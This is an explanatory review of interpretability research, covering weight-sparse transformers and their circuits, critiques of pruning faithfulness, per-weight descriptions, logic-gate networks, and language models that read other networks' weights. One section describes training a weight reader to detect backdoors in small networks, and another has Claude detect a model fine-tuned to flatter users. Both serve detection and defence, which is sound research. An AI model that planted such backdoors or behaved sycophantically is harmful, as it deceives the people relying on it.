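Parameter decomposition looks for simple parts in a trained network. The alternative is to train a network whose own weights are simple enough to read. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tried this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* by forcing most of the weights to be exactly zero.

In an ordinary transformer, a neuron can read every entry of the residual stream, so the network loses nothing by spreading a concept over hundreds of entries. If each neuron has only a few connections, spreading a concept quickly uses them up, because every neuron that uses the concept needs a connection to each entry involved. The limit also removes the freedom to rotate the stream, because a rotation would make most of the zero weights nonzero. Single entries, which Gao and colleagues call channels, may therefore be meaningful. In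 a short post on *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao adds that zero weights are a straightforward way to be sure that a network has no interference weights. This assumes that the network's features are its neurons and channels, not directions that overlap across them.

### Zeroing the weights and finding the circuits

The networks resemble GPT-2, typically with eight layers and 2,048 channels, and learn to predict Python code. After each training step, the program keeps the largest weights in every matrix and sets the rest to zero. It starts with all the weights and gradually lowers the share it keeps over the first half of training, down to about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models. A zeroed weight can return if a later step makes it large enough. The limit also covers biases and token vectors, and the networks may use only about a quarter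 of their activations at a time. The only exempt part is a full table of scores for which token tends to follow which. The table is easy to interpret, and it means the sparse weights don't need to store common pairs of tokens.

Even a network with few connections is too large to read whole, so Gao and colleagues looked for the part that performs a given task. They wrote 20 tasks in which the network chooses between two possible next tokens in a piece of Python. In one task, it must decide whether a string should end with a single or a double quote, and in another, whether a variable holds a set or a string. For each task, a pruning program searches for the smallest circuit that still performs it. A node in the circuit is a neuron, an attention channel (one entry of a head's query, key or value), or a place where a layer reads from or writes to one residual channel. An edge is a nonzero weight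 between two nodes. For example, a neuron that reads from one channel and writes to another forms a circuit with three nodes and two edges.

The program gives each node a switch that, when off, fixes the node's activation at its average over the training text. Gradient descent adjusts the switches to lower the sum of the task loss and a penalty for each node left on. The usual target is a task loss of 0.15, at which the typical probability of the correct answer is about 86%. The switches are the same for every prompt and token position, so a circuit is meant to explain a whole task, unlike the graphs in *Circuit Tracing*, which each cover a single prompt.

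### Smaller circuits, at a price

Gao and colleagues compared a sparse network with a dense one that predicted Python equally well. Averaged over the tasks, the sparse network's circuits had about one sixteenth as many edges as the dense network's at any given task loss. The circuits were also necessary for the tasks, since performance collapsed when the researchers fixed only a circuit's nodes at their average values and left the rest of the network running.

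Setting more weights to zero in a network of fixed total size gives smaller circuits but worse predictions. A wider network with the same number of nonzero weights has both smaller circuits and better predictions, since the same connections can be spread over more neurons. Longer training improved the predictions but generally made the circuits larger. The method has worked with up to tens of millions of nonzero weights, but Gao and colleagues have not managed to go well beyond that while keeping the circuits readable. Sparse networks also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense ones of similar ability.

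The team also tested how closely the circuits approximate on/off logic. They replaced the activation of every node in a circuit with a step function with two possible values, making each node something like a threshold unit. Many circuits still performed their tasks, but the results were noisy, and some nodes clearly needed more than two values. One channel, for example, has three levels, for text outside a list, inside a list, and inside a nested list. Sparser weights made the circuits smaller but generally made this replacement work less well, so a circuit with few connections isn't necessarily closer to a logical formula.

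### How the network closes a quotation

The researchers chose three circuits because they looked simple, and interpreted them by hand in about a day each. The clearest one, which closes strings, has 12 nodes and 9 edges and works in two steps.

1. Two neurons in the first MLP read the token that opens the string. One is positive for either kind of quote, so it detects quotes. The other is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one, so it records the type.
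2. An attention head in a later layer uses the detector as its key and the type as its value. Its query is practically constant. The last token therefore attends to the opening quote and copies the type, and the sign of the copied value decides which quote the network predicts.

If the opening quote has an attention score of 5 and each of 20 other tokens has a score of 0, the quote gets e⁵ ÷ (e⁵ + 20), or 88%, of the attention. If its type is +1 and the other tokens have a value of 0, the head writes +0.88 and the network predicts a double quote. With a type of −1, the network predicts a single quote. These numbers are invented, but the real circuit works the same way.

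This is close to the 1943 reading of a threshold unit, since every connection has a sign that makes sense given the names at both ends. The researchers still relied on data, because they needed the task to find the circuit and the activations to name its nodes. They hope to do without the task eventually. The circuit's two central neurons and two central attention channels have only 41 edges to the rest of the network, of which the circuit uses 9, so someone could plausibly trace all 41. Some, but not all, of the nodes also keep a single meaning across all the training text.

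### A reading that predicted a failure

The second circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. The opening-bracket token writes to three channels, and a value channel in an attention head adds them up to form a bracket detector. The head attends almost equally to every token, so its output is the average of the detector over the text so far. A second head promotes the double closing bracket only when this average is above a cut-off.

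So the network uses the *share* of tokens that are opening brackets as a measure of depth. This suggests two ways to make it give wrong answers. The table uses made-up numbers and a cut-off of 0.075.

| Text | Opening brackets | Tokens so far | Average | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list | 1 | 20 | 0.05 | one closing bracket (right) |
| Nested list | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | two (right) |
| Long nested list | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | one (wrong) |
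| Flat list after a comment with a stray bracket | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | two (wrong) |

Gao and colleagues produced both failures in the complete network. A stray bracket in a code comment caused one error, and long nested lists made the network predict a single bracket. The long lists also caused errors in the pruned circuit and in dense networks of similar ability. These results are better evidence for the circuit than a low task loss, because the researchers predicted the failures from the circuit and then found them on inputs unlike those used for pruning.

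The bracket circuit is less tidy than the quote circuit. Gao and colleagues simplified it by hand, for instance by removing a later layer that repeated the same computation and scaling up the earlier layer to compensate. The circuit's six main channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and the parts they left out of the description have another 1,217. The researchers doubt that anyone could trace the circuit without examples of the task.

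The explanation of the third circuit, which tracks whether a variable called "current" is a set or a string, is less certain. One attention head copies the variable's name to the place where the code assigns its value. A later head finds that place by matching the name, and copies the type to where the network needs it. This resembles the two steps of an induction head. The three explanations cover a tiny part of what the networks do, and OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) says that large parts of their computation "remain uninterpreted".

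### Circuits that the network doesn't use

A circuit that performs a task when everything else is frozen may still not be what the complete network uses. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) tested this on two-layer networks with 0.5 to 1.3 million nonzero weights, trained on simple children's stories. It largely reproduced the main result. Sparse networks had smaller circuits than a dense one on two tasks, and two of the three sparse networks did on a third. The circuits also looked interpretable, but four further experiments suggested that they were not faithful to the complete network.

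The first used a nonsense task, in which the network had to continue sentences such as "when leo went to the woods" with "is" if the name was male and "when" if it was female. No network would learn this from stories, yet pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that got more than 95% of cases right. The sensible version, with "he" and "she", needed only about 10 nodes. That difference is somewhat reassuring, but a researcher could still mistake a 30-node circuit for a real finding.

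In the sensible version, the complete network relies on an attention head that attends from the last token to the name. The pruned circuit has no query or key nodes, so its head attends equally to every token. It still gets the right answer because its value nodes respond strongly to names and hardly at all to other words. The circuit therefore doesn't show how the complete network finds the name.

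Pruning also changed what individual nodes represented. In a pruned circuit for punctuation, one node distinguished questions from statements, and the circuit used it to rule out a question mark. In the complete network, the same node's activation at the end of a sentence did not indicate whether the sentence was a question, so a name based on its role in the circuit would have been wrong for the network.

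The last experiment compared circuits from different random starts. In sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", the pronoun refers to the first person. The examples used for pruning always paired a man with a woman, so a circuit could choose the right pronoun by matching the first person's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second person's. Only the first rule works when both people have the same gender. The complete network got 81% of those sentences right, so it can't have been relying on the second rule. Of 100 pruning runs, 77 reached the target loss, but many of these produced circuits that followed the second rule and failed almost completely on same-gender sentences.

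Normalisation explains part of the problem. Suppose a network writes 1 unit in the direction of the right answer and 10 units in other directions. Normalisation divides by the length of the whole vector, which leaves 1 ÷ √(1 + 100), or about 0.1, for the right answer. If pruning removes nine tenths of the rest, the same contribution becomes 1 ÷ √(1 + 1), or 0.71. A few nodes can then produce an effect that required many nodes in the complete network. When Drori kept the divisor at its original value, the circuits needed to reach a given loss became much larger. They generalised better in one network but worse in another, so fixing the divisor is not enough to solve the problem.

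It is unclear how far the criticism applies to the OpenAI circuits. Drori switched nodes off by setting them to zero because this gave smaller circuits than fixing them at their averages, but later conceded that averages might have given more faithful ones. Using averages would have required about 100 nodes for a task as simple as choosing between "he" and "she". One commenter on Drori's post, apparently a member of Gao's team judging by the wording, called the evidence that nodes change their roles "very crisp". The commenter was surprised that zeros gave smaller circuits, since "in our experiments we generally found the opposite". Another commenter had seen similar problems in parameter decomposition and recommended adversarial ablation.

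Gao and colleagues had already acknowledged a weakness of this kind. A stricter test would replace each discarded node's activation with any value it takes on real text, not only the average. In their early experiments, this test was much harder for circuits to pass.

Drori's results are evidence against the pruning method, as Drori says, and leave open whether sparse training makes networks more readable. But the sixteenfold difference was measured by pruning, so it needs to be checked with a method that finds only circuits the network uses. The evidence for the bracket circuit is stronger, because its predictions held in the unpruned network.

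### Fewer weights without simpler decisions

Removing weights doesn't by itself make a network's decisions simpler. In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) took vision transformers trained to classify photographs, removed 70% or 90% of their weights, and retrained them to recover some of the lost accuracy. The remaining weights fell into more clearly separated groups. For each of 100 classes, Zhang looked for the smallest set of nodes, or circuit, that reproduced the model's decisions about that class. The search limited the effect of normalisation described above, and Zhang compared circuits that matched their models equally well.

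In the original model, a circuit contained 15.0% of all nodes on average. In the four versions pruned by the main method, circuits were 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points larger. They contained about a third as many weights at 70% sparsity and a ninth as many at 90%, but only because pruning had removed weights throughout the model. Without the limit on normalisation, the pruned models' circuits would have looked smaller.

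This doesn't contradict Gao and colleagues, whose networks learned their tasks with few connections and had far fewer of them. But their figure counts edges, and a circuit in a sparser network will have fewer edges than one with the same number of nodes in a denser network, even if both involve the same number of concepts. Fewer edges still make a circuit easier to trace, but the number of nodes a reader must name may have fallen by much less than a factor of 16.

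### A description for each weight

Starting from tasks teaches us only about the weights those tasks involve. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) instead started from single weights and asked when each one matters across the whole training distribution.

1. Set one MLP weight to zero, run the network on a body of text, and record how much its predictions change at each token.
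2. Show the places with the largest changes, with eight tokens of context on either side, to a language model. It writes a short Python function that is meant to be true wherever the weight matters. The program collects 100 such functions.
3. Test each function by restoring the weight only where the function is true, and then only where it is false.
4. Keep the function with the best score.

The first test in step 3 gives the recovery, which is the share of the damage from removing a weight that disappears when the weight is restored only where the function is true. The second gives the inverse, the share that disappears when the weight is restored only where the function is false. The score is the smaller of the recovery and 1 minus the inverse. Suppose removing a weight raises the loss by 10 units. If restoring it where the function is true leaves a rise of 1, the recovery is 0.9. If restoring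 it where the function is false leaves a rise of 8, the inverse is 0.2. The score is then 0.8, which passes the threshold of 0.75. The function must also be false for at least half of all tokens, since otherwise "always" would be an acceptable description. A function that is true for a random half of the tokens would score only about 0.5.

A description can fit one text by accident, so the program also tests the chosen function on text that was not used to write or select it. In the strictest version, a weight passes only if its average score over ten such texts is high enough and reliably above the score of an uninformative description.

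| Network | Passed on one new text | Passed across ten new texts |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse network | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse network | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense network | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, a dense open model | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages refer to nonzero weights. According to the paper's abstract, 12 to 31% of weights in the sparse networks have such a description, but this range matches neither column. The order of the four networks is more dependable than the percentages, because it stayed the same when four different language models wrote the functions, while the rates differed by up to about 30 percentage points. In the sparse networks, the weights with large effects were the most likely to pass, at about one in four.

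Some descriptions are very simple, such as "the current token is *import* or *from*". Others give more detail than a label for the whole neuron would. One neuron in the sparse Python network responds to numbers, and each of its nine incoming weights has its own description. Several of these distinguish numbers by how many digits they have. In Drori's network, a neuron that responds to verbs of speaking has positive weights for words like "said" and "whispered", and negative ones for "thought" and "believed". The neuron's activation alone would not reveal that the second group of words suppresses it.

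The descriptions cover when a weight matters but not what it contributes, so they don't amount to a program. They also have to be rules about nearby tokens. For one weight in the quote-closing circuit, the best rule about the current token alone scored −0.98, while a rule that could also use up to eight earlier tokens scored 0.83. Weights that depend on meaning or on more distant text will fail the test even if they have a clear role. Most nonzero weights failed the test, even in the sparsest network.

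### Getting back to dense networks

Nearly all useful networks are dense, so a method that works only on specially trained sparse ones is of limited help. Gao and colleagues tried to connect the two kinds with "bridges". They trained a sparse network beside an existing dense one and added a pair of maps before every attention and MLP layer. One map converts the dense network's activations into the sparse network's, and the other converts them back. The maps had to be accurate, and hybrids that use one network up to some layer and the other after it had to still work. The training penalised any difference between the hybrids' predictions and the dense network's.

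The published evidence for bridges is two interventions on a four-layer dense network. In the first, Gao and colleagues gave the network a string with a double quote and changed the sparse network's quote-type channel to the value it has for a single quote. They used the bridge to apply the change to the dense network, and its probability of a single quote rose steeply. In the second, they altered a channel for lines of code that should end in a colon, and the dense network's predictions moved in the expected direction but less strongly. The sparse network's channels therefore correspond to directions that affect the dense network's predictions. Two examples of steering don't show that both networks compute their answers in the same way, and the researchers call the results preliminary.

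In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) approximate each weight matrix W of a dense network by a product AB, where A and B are mostly zeros, without training a second network. Each column of A, together with the matching row of B, forms a unit that reads from some inputs and writes to some outputs. Like a parameter subcomponent, this unit is a rank-one matrix, but it has a limited number of connections and needs no second network to estimate when it matters. The program improves A and B in turn, keeping the other fixed and discarding the smallest entries each time. It normally fits AB to reproduce W's outputs on a small sample of text. A variant uses only the weights and makes AB as close to W as possible. This variant copies W more closely but preserves the model's predictions less well when most entries must be zero.

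Replacing one MLP matrix in GPT-2 small took a few thousand tokens of text, compared with about a million for transcoders of similar accuracy. Yan and colleagues applied the method to one matrix at a time in larger models, up to Qwen3.5-27B (27 billion parameters). They also replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 small at once.

| Network with 26.77 million nonzero weights | Text used (tokens) | Loss on held-out text |
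|---|---|---|
| Decomposed GPT-2 small | 4.19 million | 3.90 |
| The same, after retraining the nonzero values | 20.6 million | 3.44 |
| Sparse network trained from scratch | 2.88 billion | 3.45 |

The errors of 48 approximations evidently add up, and retraining repairs much of the damage. But the retrained network is no longer just a rewriting of GPT-2's weights. Judging by its loss, it predicts text about as well as the sparse network, but it may compute its predictions differently from GPT-2. All three networks also keep nearly a third as many weights as GPT-2 has in those matrices, far more than one in 1,000.

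To compare readability, Yan and colleagues picked out the units that mattered most for four language tasks and counted their connections. Their circuits needed fewer connections than those built from transcoder features, a modified form of VPD, or singular directions, which reproduce the matrix exactly. The difference from singular directions is partly due to the counting method. A singular direction of an MLP output matrix in GPT-2 small connects to all 3,072 neurons and all 768 entries of the stream, so it adds 3,840 connections by definition.

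The new units are not very sparse either. One experiment had 9,208 of them across 12 matrices, or about 767 per matrix. At that count, each unit has about 1,500 connections under the setting that keeps half as many nonzero numbers as the original matrix. On the output side, these connections lead to unlabeled entries of a dense network's residual stream. A reader still has to work out what each unit does from activations. Yan and colleagues did this for six important units in a task about comparing numbers, and found that four responded to numbers, quantities or measurements.

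### Networks made of logic gates

The most literal way to get logic out of a trained network is to build the network from logic gates. *Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (Felix Petersen and colleagues, 2022) shows how to train such a network with gradient descent. Each unit has two inputs, which are chosen at random before training and then fixed. For each unit, training selects one of the 16 possible rules on two inputs, which include AND, OR and XOR.

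A choice among 16 rules isn't differentiable, so during training each unit outputs a weighted average of all 16, and gradient descent adjusts the weights. The gates also work with numbers between 0 and 1 during training. For inputs a and b, AND becomes ab, OR becomes a + b − ab, and XOR becomes a + b − 2ab. Inputs of 0.9 and 0.8 give 0.72, 0.98 and 0.26. After training, each unit keeps only the rule with the largest weight. The network is then an ordinary digital circuit, and it classifies an image by counting how many of the gates assigned to each class are on.

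The purpose was speed, since computers execute such gates very quickly. But the network is also easier to read, because it avoids most of the difficulties described in the previous sections. Apart from the final count it has no weights, so there are no polysemantic weights to interpret. Every gate has an exact rule that can be read without any data, and substituting the rules into each other gives a formula over the inputs, as McCulloch and Pitts did in 1943.

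The formula for a whole network is harder to read. Networks for recognising handwritten digits use tens of thousands of gates or more, and a later convolutional version for small colour photographs uses millions. Because the wiring is random, the gates, like Rosenblatt's association units, respond to exact conditions that have no ordinary names, and gates in later layers combine many such conditions.

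Even a rule that can be stated briefly is hard to recognise in a circuit of logic gates. "At least 11 of 21 inputs are on" can be built from 88 two-input gates, which add up the inputs in binary and compare the total with 11. This is far shorter than the list of 352,716 cases, but someone who reads the gates one by one will see only ANDs, ORs and XORs until they notice that groups of five gates form adders and that the adders count the inputs. Engineers who work out the design of an unfamiliar chip face the same task, but they can look for standard parts because another engineer put them there. Nothing in gradient descent requires a counter to be built from standard adders, so a trained circuit may do the same job without containing any part that an engineer would recognise.

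## Language models that read weights

People struggle to read a network's weights largely because there are so many of them. Language models process long inputs quickly and have already learned the published techniques for analysing networks, so researchers have begun giving them the weights to read.

In *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability*, Atkinson (2024) suggests training a neural network to map another network's weights directly to an interpretation, since weights determine what a network does and neural networks can learn almost any function. Much of the work on this idea has had a smaller aim, such as recovering a network's training settings or test accuracy. More recently, researchers have tried to generate descriptions, some by training a model on solved examples and others by giving the weights as text to a general-purpose model not trained for the task.

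### Where the solved examples come from

A model that learns to interpret weights needs many networks paired with correct interpretations, and hardly any such pairs exist. *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers* (2024) creates them by running a large number of RASP programs through the *Tracr* compiler, which turns each program into transformer weights. A second model can then learn to translate the weights back into the program, with the original program as the correct answer. This model reads a whole network at once and needs no data besides the weights. Success on compiled networks is weak evidence that a method works on trained ones.

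Fine-tuning is another source of answers, because the person who fine-tunes a model knows what they taught it. Goel and colleagues (2025) used this to train models to describe, in ordinary language, how fine-tuning had changed their own weights. Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) point out in *Weight Oracles* that this method requires the earlier version of a model, because it reads the difference between two versions. They wanted a reader that could examine an unfamiliar network without an earlier version for comparison.

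### Weight Oracles and the 45% plateau

The paper uses Qwen 2.5 3B, an open language model with about 3 billion parameters, to read the weights of one-layer transformers that take four tokens and choose one of ten classes. These transformers have a residual stream of only eight or 16 dimensions. The paper puts them at about 2,000 parameters, which can't include the token vectors, since 1,000 tokens with eight numbers each already make 8,000. The weights enter Qwen as vectors rather than text. A learned map turns each row of a matrix into a vector of the kind Qwen normally receives for a token, and adds a tag for the matrix the row came from.

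Before asking for descriptions, Kabra and colleagues tested whether the reader could use the weights. They gave it a network's weights and an input, and trained it to predict the network's output. The network changed at every training step, so memorising one set of weights did not help. The reader learned to multiply a matrix by a vector. Its accuracy stayed near chance (10%) for about 2,000 steps, then jumped to about 92%. Without the tags it never learned, because it could not distinguish the weights from the vector.

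The next task was a whole MLP block, which computes

h + W₂ · GELU(W₁ · h)

where h is the vector in the residual stream and GELU is a smooth relative of ReLU. Accuracy rose to 45% and stopped there. The cause was the h at the front of the formula. Suppose h is (3, 1) and the MLP adds (−0.5, 1). The result is (2.5, 2), whose larger entry is still the first, so someone who ignored the MLP would choose the right class. If the MLP adds (−1.5, 1) instead, the result is (1.5, 2) and ignoring the MLP gives the wrong one. Kabra and colleagues found that a classifier that uses only h is right 45.1% of the time. The reader had learned to copy h and leave the MLP's weights alone.

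They concluded that the language model could multiply by one matrix but couldn't chain several multiplications, with nonlinear steps in between, in a single pass. So they ran the language model five times for each run of the small network, once for each multiplication by weights, and used ordinary code to apply the nonlinearity and normalisation between calls. This way, the language model predicted the outputs of new networks with 99% accuracy.

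This is solid evidence that a language model can take in weights intact, but it falls far short of reading logic. A few lines of code do the same multiplications exactly, and the product is an output for one input rather than a rule that covers all inputs. The plateau is probably the more useful finding, because a score of 45% on a ten-class task looks like partial understanding until somebody checks how well a reader could do without the weights.

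### Detecting hidden behaviours

Kabra and colleagues then trained readers to answer questions about a network's condition, such as whether it has dead neurons. The reader was trained for 29,000 steps on about 4,400 small networks, some of which had been deliberately given one of ten harmless defects. None had a backdoor, a hidden response set off by a particular trigger in the input. To test whether the reader would still give suspicious answers about networks with backdoors, the researchers asked it 13 questions about each of 100 new networks, half of which had one. A program combined the 13 answers into one suspicion score.

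The average score over five runs was 0.93 for the standard kind of backdoor. The score is the probability that a randomly chosen network with a backdoor looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing would score 0.5. The score fell to 0.81 on a mixture of four kinds of backdoor, some of which were made to be harder to find in the weights.

The result looks weaker when the reader has to use a cut-off to decide which networks to flag. At the cut-off that catches 94% of the standard backdoors, it also flags 20% of clean networks. If one network in 100 had a backdoor, then among 10,000 networks the reader would correctly flag 94 and wrongly flag 1,980, so fewer than one in 20 flagged networks would have a backdoor.

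Simple statistics did about as well as the trained reader on some kinds of backdoor. One hand-made measure of the attention matrices scored 0.927 on the standard kind, against 0.889 for the reader in the same comparison. On the faintest kind, that measure scored 0.445, slightly worse than guessing, while the reader scored 0.774. The case for the trained reader is that it works better when nobody knows what to look for.

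The detector seems to find backdoors without working out what the network computes. When Kabra and colleagues started it from the reader that had learned to simulate networks, the mixed score dropped from 0.81 to 0.73. A simple classifier applied to the detector's early layers already scored 0.88. Kabra and colleagues say it detects "statistical correlates of backdoors" and not the mechanism. They also expect that feeding in complete weight matrices would become impractical beyond a few million parameters.

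### Giving the numbers to a general model

In November 2026 Rikiya Takehi and three colleagues published a blog post with much larger claims. They gave the weights of other networks, as printed numbers, to GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model with no special training for the task. They then asked it in plain language what the networks did, how to repair them, or what weights a new network should have. They call this weight-space programming.

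According to the post summarised in *Same Fix, Different Weights* (Kundu, 2026), Astra named the game that each of four small networks played. It also repaired a network that drove a simulated car into a ramp and stalled, changing 3.5% of the network's weights. It wrote game-playing networks from scratch, without training, that beat trained ones. It raised the score of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model, on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1% by changing 0.016% of the model's weights. Most of the experiments had between one and four attempts, and Kundu found no grading rules or controls in the post.

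Kundu repeated all eight experiments with a different model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and wrote down the grading rules for each before starting it. The networks and games were mostly new, so comparing the columns below doesn't show which model is better.

| What the model had to find from the weights | GPT-6 Astra, as Takehi and colleagues report | Claude Opus 5.5, in Kundu's tests |
|---|---|---|
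| The game a network plays | 4 of 4 networks | 14 of 20 attempts |
| The shape an image generator draws | 3 of 3 networks | 9 of 15 attempts |
| The attention heads that copy | exact in 3 of 3 networks | found in 15 of 15 runs |
| The language of the training text | 6 of 6 attempts | 5 of 15 runs |
| Which of two models flatters the user | 0 of 4 attempts | 6 of 6 runs |

Claude's identification of copying heads is the best evidence that it actually read the weights. Kundu trained three four-layer transformers, with about 7 million parameters each, on Python code, English, and Japanese in Roman letters, then removed the matrices that connect them to characters. Claude could use Python to do calculations on the remaining weights but could not run the networks. In all 15 runs, it computed the query-key and output-value products of every head and looked for heads that draw on heads in an earlier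 layer. Elhage and colleagues used this method for induction heads, but nobody had suggested it to Claude. Kundu then ran the complete networks to measure the heads' attention. Claude's list had always included the head that copies, although for two of the three networks it usually included some weak ones too.

Claude answered "English" every time when asked for the language of the training text, so the five correct runs in the table are the five in which the network had been trained on English. Its calculations contained a clue to the language, since the Python network seemed to distinguish about 75 to 100 characters and the other two only 26 to 38, but Claude explained the difference away.

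For the games, Claude combined what it read in the weights with what it already knew. Each network's inputs were the 128 bytes of an Atari console's memory, and the prompt did not explain what any byte meant. Claude picked out the bytes with unusually large weights, and Kundu confirmed that these were the right ones. Claude then matched several of them to published maps of the games' memory, identifying, for example, the byte that holds the ball's position in Breakout. For Ms. Pac-Man, it also found the bytes with large weights, but it recalled no map that fitted them and was wrong in all five attempts.

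The result for the flattering models is harder to judge. Kundu fine-tuned three pairs of models with 270 million parameters, training one of each pair to answer correctly and the other to repeat whatever answer the user suggested. Claude picked out the flattering model in all six runs, because some of that model's late attention heads copied answer labels such as "A" and "B" more strongly. But the two runs on each pair were nearly the same, so the six correct answers are little more evidence than three, and guessing would get all three pairs right one time in eight. Kundu also gave Claude the models' vocabulary and token vectors, which Takehi and colleagues may not have done.

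### Telling reading from guessing

A correct answer is weak evidence that a language model can read weights if it could have given the same answer without them. A network that takes small colour images and has ten outputs has the same shape as thousands of networks trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of photographs of animals and vehicles. Someone who always answered "CIFAR-10" when asked what such a network was trained on would often be right.

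*Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (Ahmed, 2026) includes controls for this. Ahmed trained image classifiers with about 125,000 parameters on five data sets and gave Claude Opus 5.5 the weights as text, without tools or class names. The table lists these controls beside Kundu's.

| Control | What changes | What a guesser would do | What Claude did |
|---|---|---|---|
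| Untrained network | The weights are random, the shape is the same | Name a task anyway | Called all 10 untrained |
| Hidden units reordered | The order of the numbers, but not the function | Give the same answer as before | Named the game in 6 of 8 attempts |
| Weights shuffled | Every matrix keeps its values but loses its structure | Name the usual data set | Answered CIFAR-10, but with confidence down from 90% to 45% |
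| Outputs relabelled | The order of the classes, but not what the network has learned | Give the usual names in the usual order | Found the grouping and misnamed the classes |

The relabelling experiment is the most informative. In CIFAR-10's standard order, the vehicles are outputs 0, 1, 8 and 9. Ahmed moved them to 2, 4, 5 and 7. Claude correctly reported that outputs 2, 4, 5 and 7 belong together, which it could only have got from the weights, since the standard grouping is different. But it also said that the clusters matched the standard order, so it labelled automobiles as deer and trucks as horses. It interpreted nine class pairs, all incorrectly. In another session, on a network with the standard order, Claude described the problem accurately: "The weights show which outputs pair up, but not which member is which."

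The grouping came from the numbers but the names came from memory, a difference that an ordinary test would not reveal. A reader who had traced the features back to the image could have noticed that output 4 responds to things with wheels, regardless of its position in the list.

Shuffling the weights is a less precise test because it destroys the information any reader would use. A good reader should say that the network makes no sense. Claude reported that the split between vehicles and animals was missing, but it didn't recognise that the weights were scrambled and still described them as suited to natural colour photographs.

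Untrained networks are relatively easy to recognise because their weights have a characteristic spread and their biases are sometimes exactly zero. Kundu's results show that passing this control is not enough. Kundu trained networks on four simple control tasks and padded their inputs and outputs to a common size so that the shape wouldn't reveal the task. However, the common size was that of LunarLander, one of the four tasks. Claude identified every untrained network correctly but answered "LunarLander" for 26 of the 28 trained ones. With a different padding, it named another benchmark of that shape in 21 of 28 attempts. It was right in the other seven, which were the only attempts where its reasoning mentioned unused inputs.

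Reordering the hidden units does very little to show whether Claude is reading the weights or guessing. Claude seems to work row by row and column by column, and each row still contains the same numbers in a different order, so its answers would stay the same in either case.

Claude again found structure and gave it a familiar name when it read Ahmed's other networks. It identified a classifier of fast-food photographs as a CIFAR-10 classifier, and mistook a classifier of Japanese characters for one trained on the handwritten digits of MNIST. It described a nearly perfect classifier of satellite images as a classifier of animals. In that network, it correctly found a unit that responds to something dark green and raises output 4, but it labeled the output "frog" when it stands for trees.

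Claude often gave impressive answers to questions about arithmetic at the edges of the network. Ahmed stopped two networks after three training steps, and Claude worked out the number of steps from each network's weights. These networks store running averages that start at 1 and retain 90% of their old value at every step. If the new measurements are close to zero, the average after three steps is about 0.9³, or 0.729, and some of the stored values were near that. Ahmed found no sign that Claude followed signals through the middle layers, and in several sessions Claude said it had only sampled them. Following 125,000 weights by hand in one reply may be too much for any reader. Ahmed never asked for the output on a particular input, which would have tested directly whether Claude could follow the signals.

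Both follow-ups are single-author preprints. Kundu repeated most of the reading tests three to five times per network, but many of the repeats were almost identical. Ahmed ran most conditions once, including the relabelled and shuffled networks, and the question used for those two invited the name of a well-known data set. The scoring was also done through Claude, and no second person checked it. I trust the pattern the two papers share more than any single percentage in either.

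### Why a successful repair proves little

Repairing a network seems like a stricter test than describing it, because the repaired network either works or doesn't. Kundu gave Claude the weights of a network that controls a car in a valley. The car's engine is too weak to climb the hill directly, so the car has to rock back and forth. This network always pushed right and never reached the flag. Claude also received the game's source code and a record of one failed attempt. Each time, it had to answer in a single reply, without testing its changes. All five replies worked, with success rates of at least 99.9% over 1,024 games.

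In every reply, Claude repurposed one hidden unit, setting its weights so that it computes tanh(1000v), where v is the car's velocity. The result is close to +1 when the car moves right and −1 when it moves left. Claude then connected this unit to the outputs so that the car always pushes in the direction it is already moving, which is the textbook solution. Four of the five replies switched off the other units' connections to the output, and the fifth left them on but outweighed them. For a network that made a lunar lander hover forever, all five replies rebuilt a published landing program from memory, and the best landed in the right place 85.6% of the time.

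Claude diagnosed both faults correctly, so it had read something from the weights. But the repairs depended on knowing how to solve the task and how to write the solution in weights, not on understanding what the networks had learned. Braun and colleagues' emoticon edit is better evidence of reading, because they changed a component they had already interpreted and left the rest of the model unchanged.

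The same doubt applies to networks that language models write from scratch. *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (2026) suggests that the language model first works out a symbolic solution and then expresses it in weights. As evidence, it cites 21 transformers for language tasks that Singh and colleagues (2026) released. In these transformers, 99% of the parameters are exactly zero, and 95% of the rest are small whole numbers or powers of two. Such networks are readable for the same reason as McCulloch and Pitts's nets, whose weights were chosen to carry out logic that was already known.

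In the most striking repair, Claude edited Qwen3.5-0.8B using 50 rounds of 64 practice problems and raised its score on the mathematics test from 6.7% to 58.1%. Kundu reproduced the gain. In 93.3% of its answers, the unedited model kept going, mostly repeating itself, until it ran out of room. Every answer it finished was correct. Claude's edit made the word "Wait" less likely and the marker that ends the model's reasoning more likely. It also multiplied all the token scores by 0.68, which has nearly the same effect as raising the temperature, the setting that controls how random the model's choices are. This scaling alone accounts for 28% of the gain, and anyone could have got that part without changing the weights.

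According to Kundu, Astra's edit instead removed a direction that two MLPs in the middle of the model write into the residual stream, which Astra had identified as the source of the repetition. Both edits stopped most of the looping and raised the score by more than 40 points, so we can't tell from the improvement whether either model had correctly explained why Qwen loops. Claude also saw practice answers and average activations from every layer, so its edit didn't come from the weights alone. On a second small model, which rarely loops, neither Astra nor Claude found an edit that helped.

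### How far reading by general models has got

Language models without tools have much more trouble reading larger networks. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026) cites an experiment by Liu and Yang in which GPT-6 Astra read networks of 353 weights reliably but did worse at 3,457. Kundu's copying heads came from networks about 2,000 times larger than that, but Claude could use Python to multiply the matrices and was looking for a pattern that researchers had described five years earlier.

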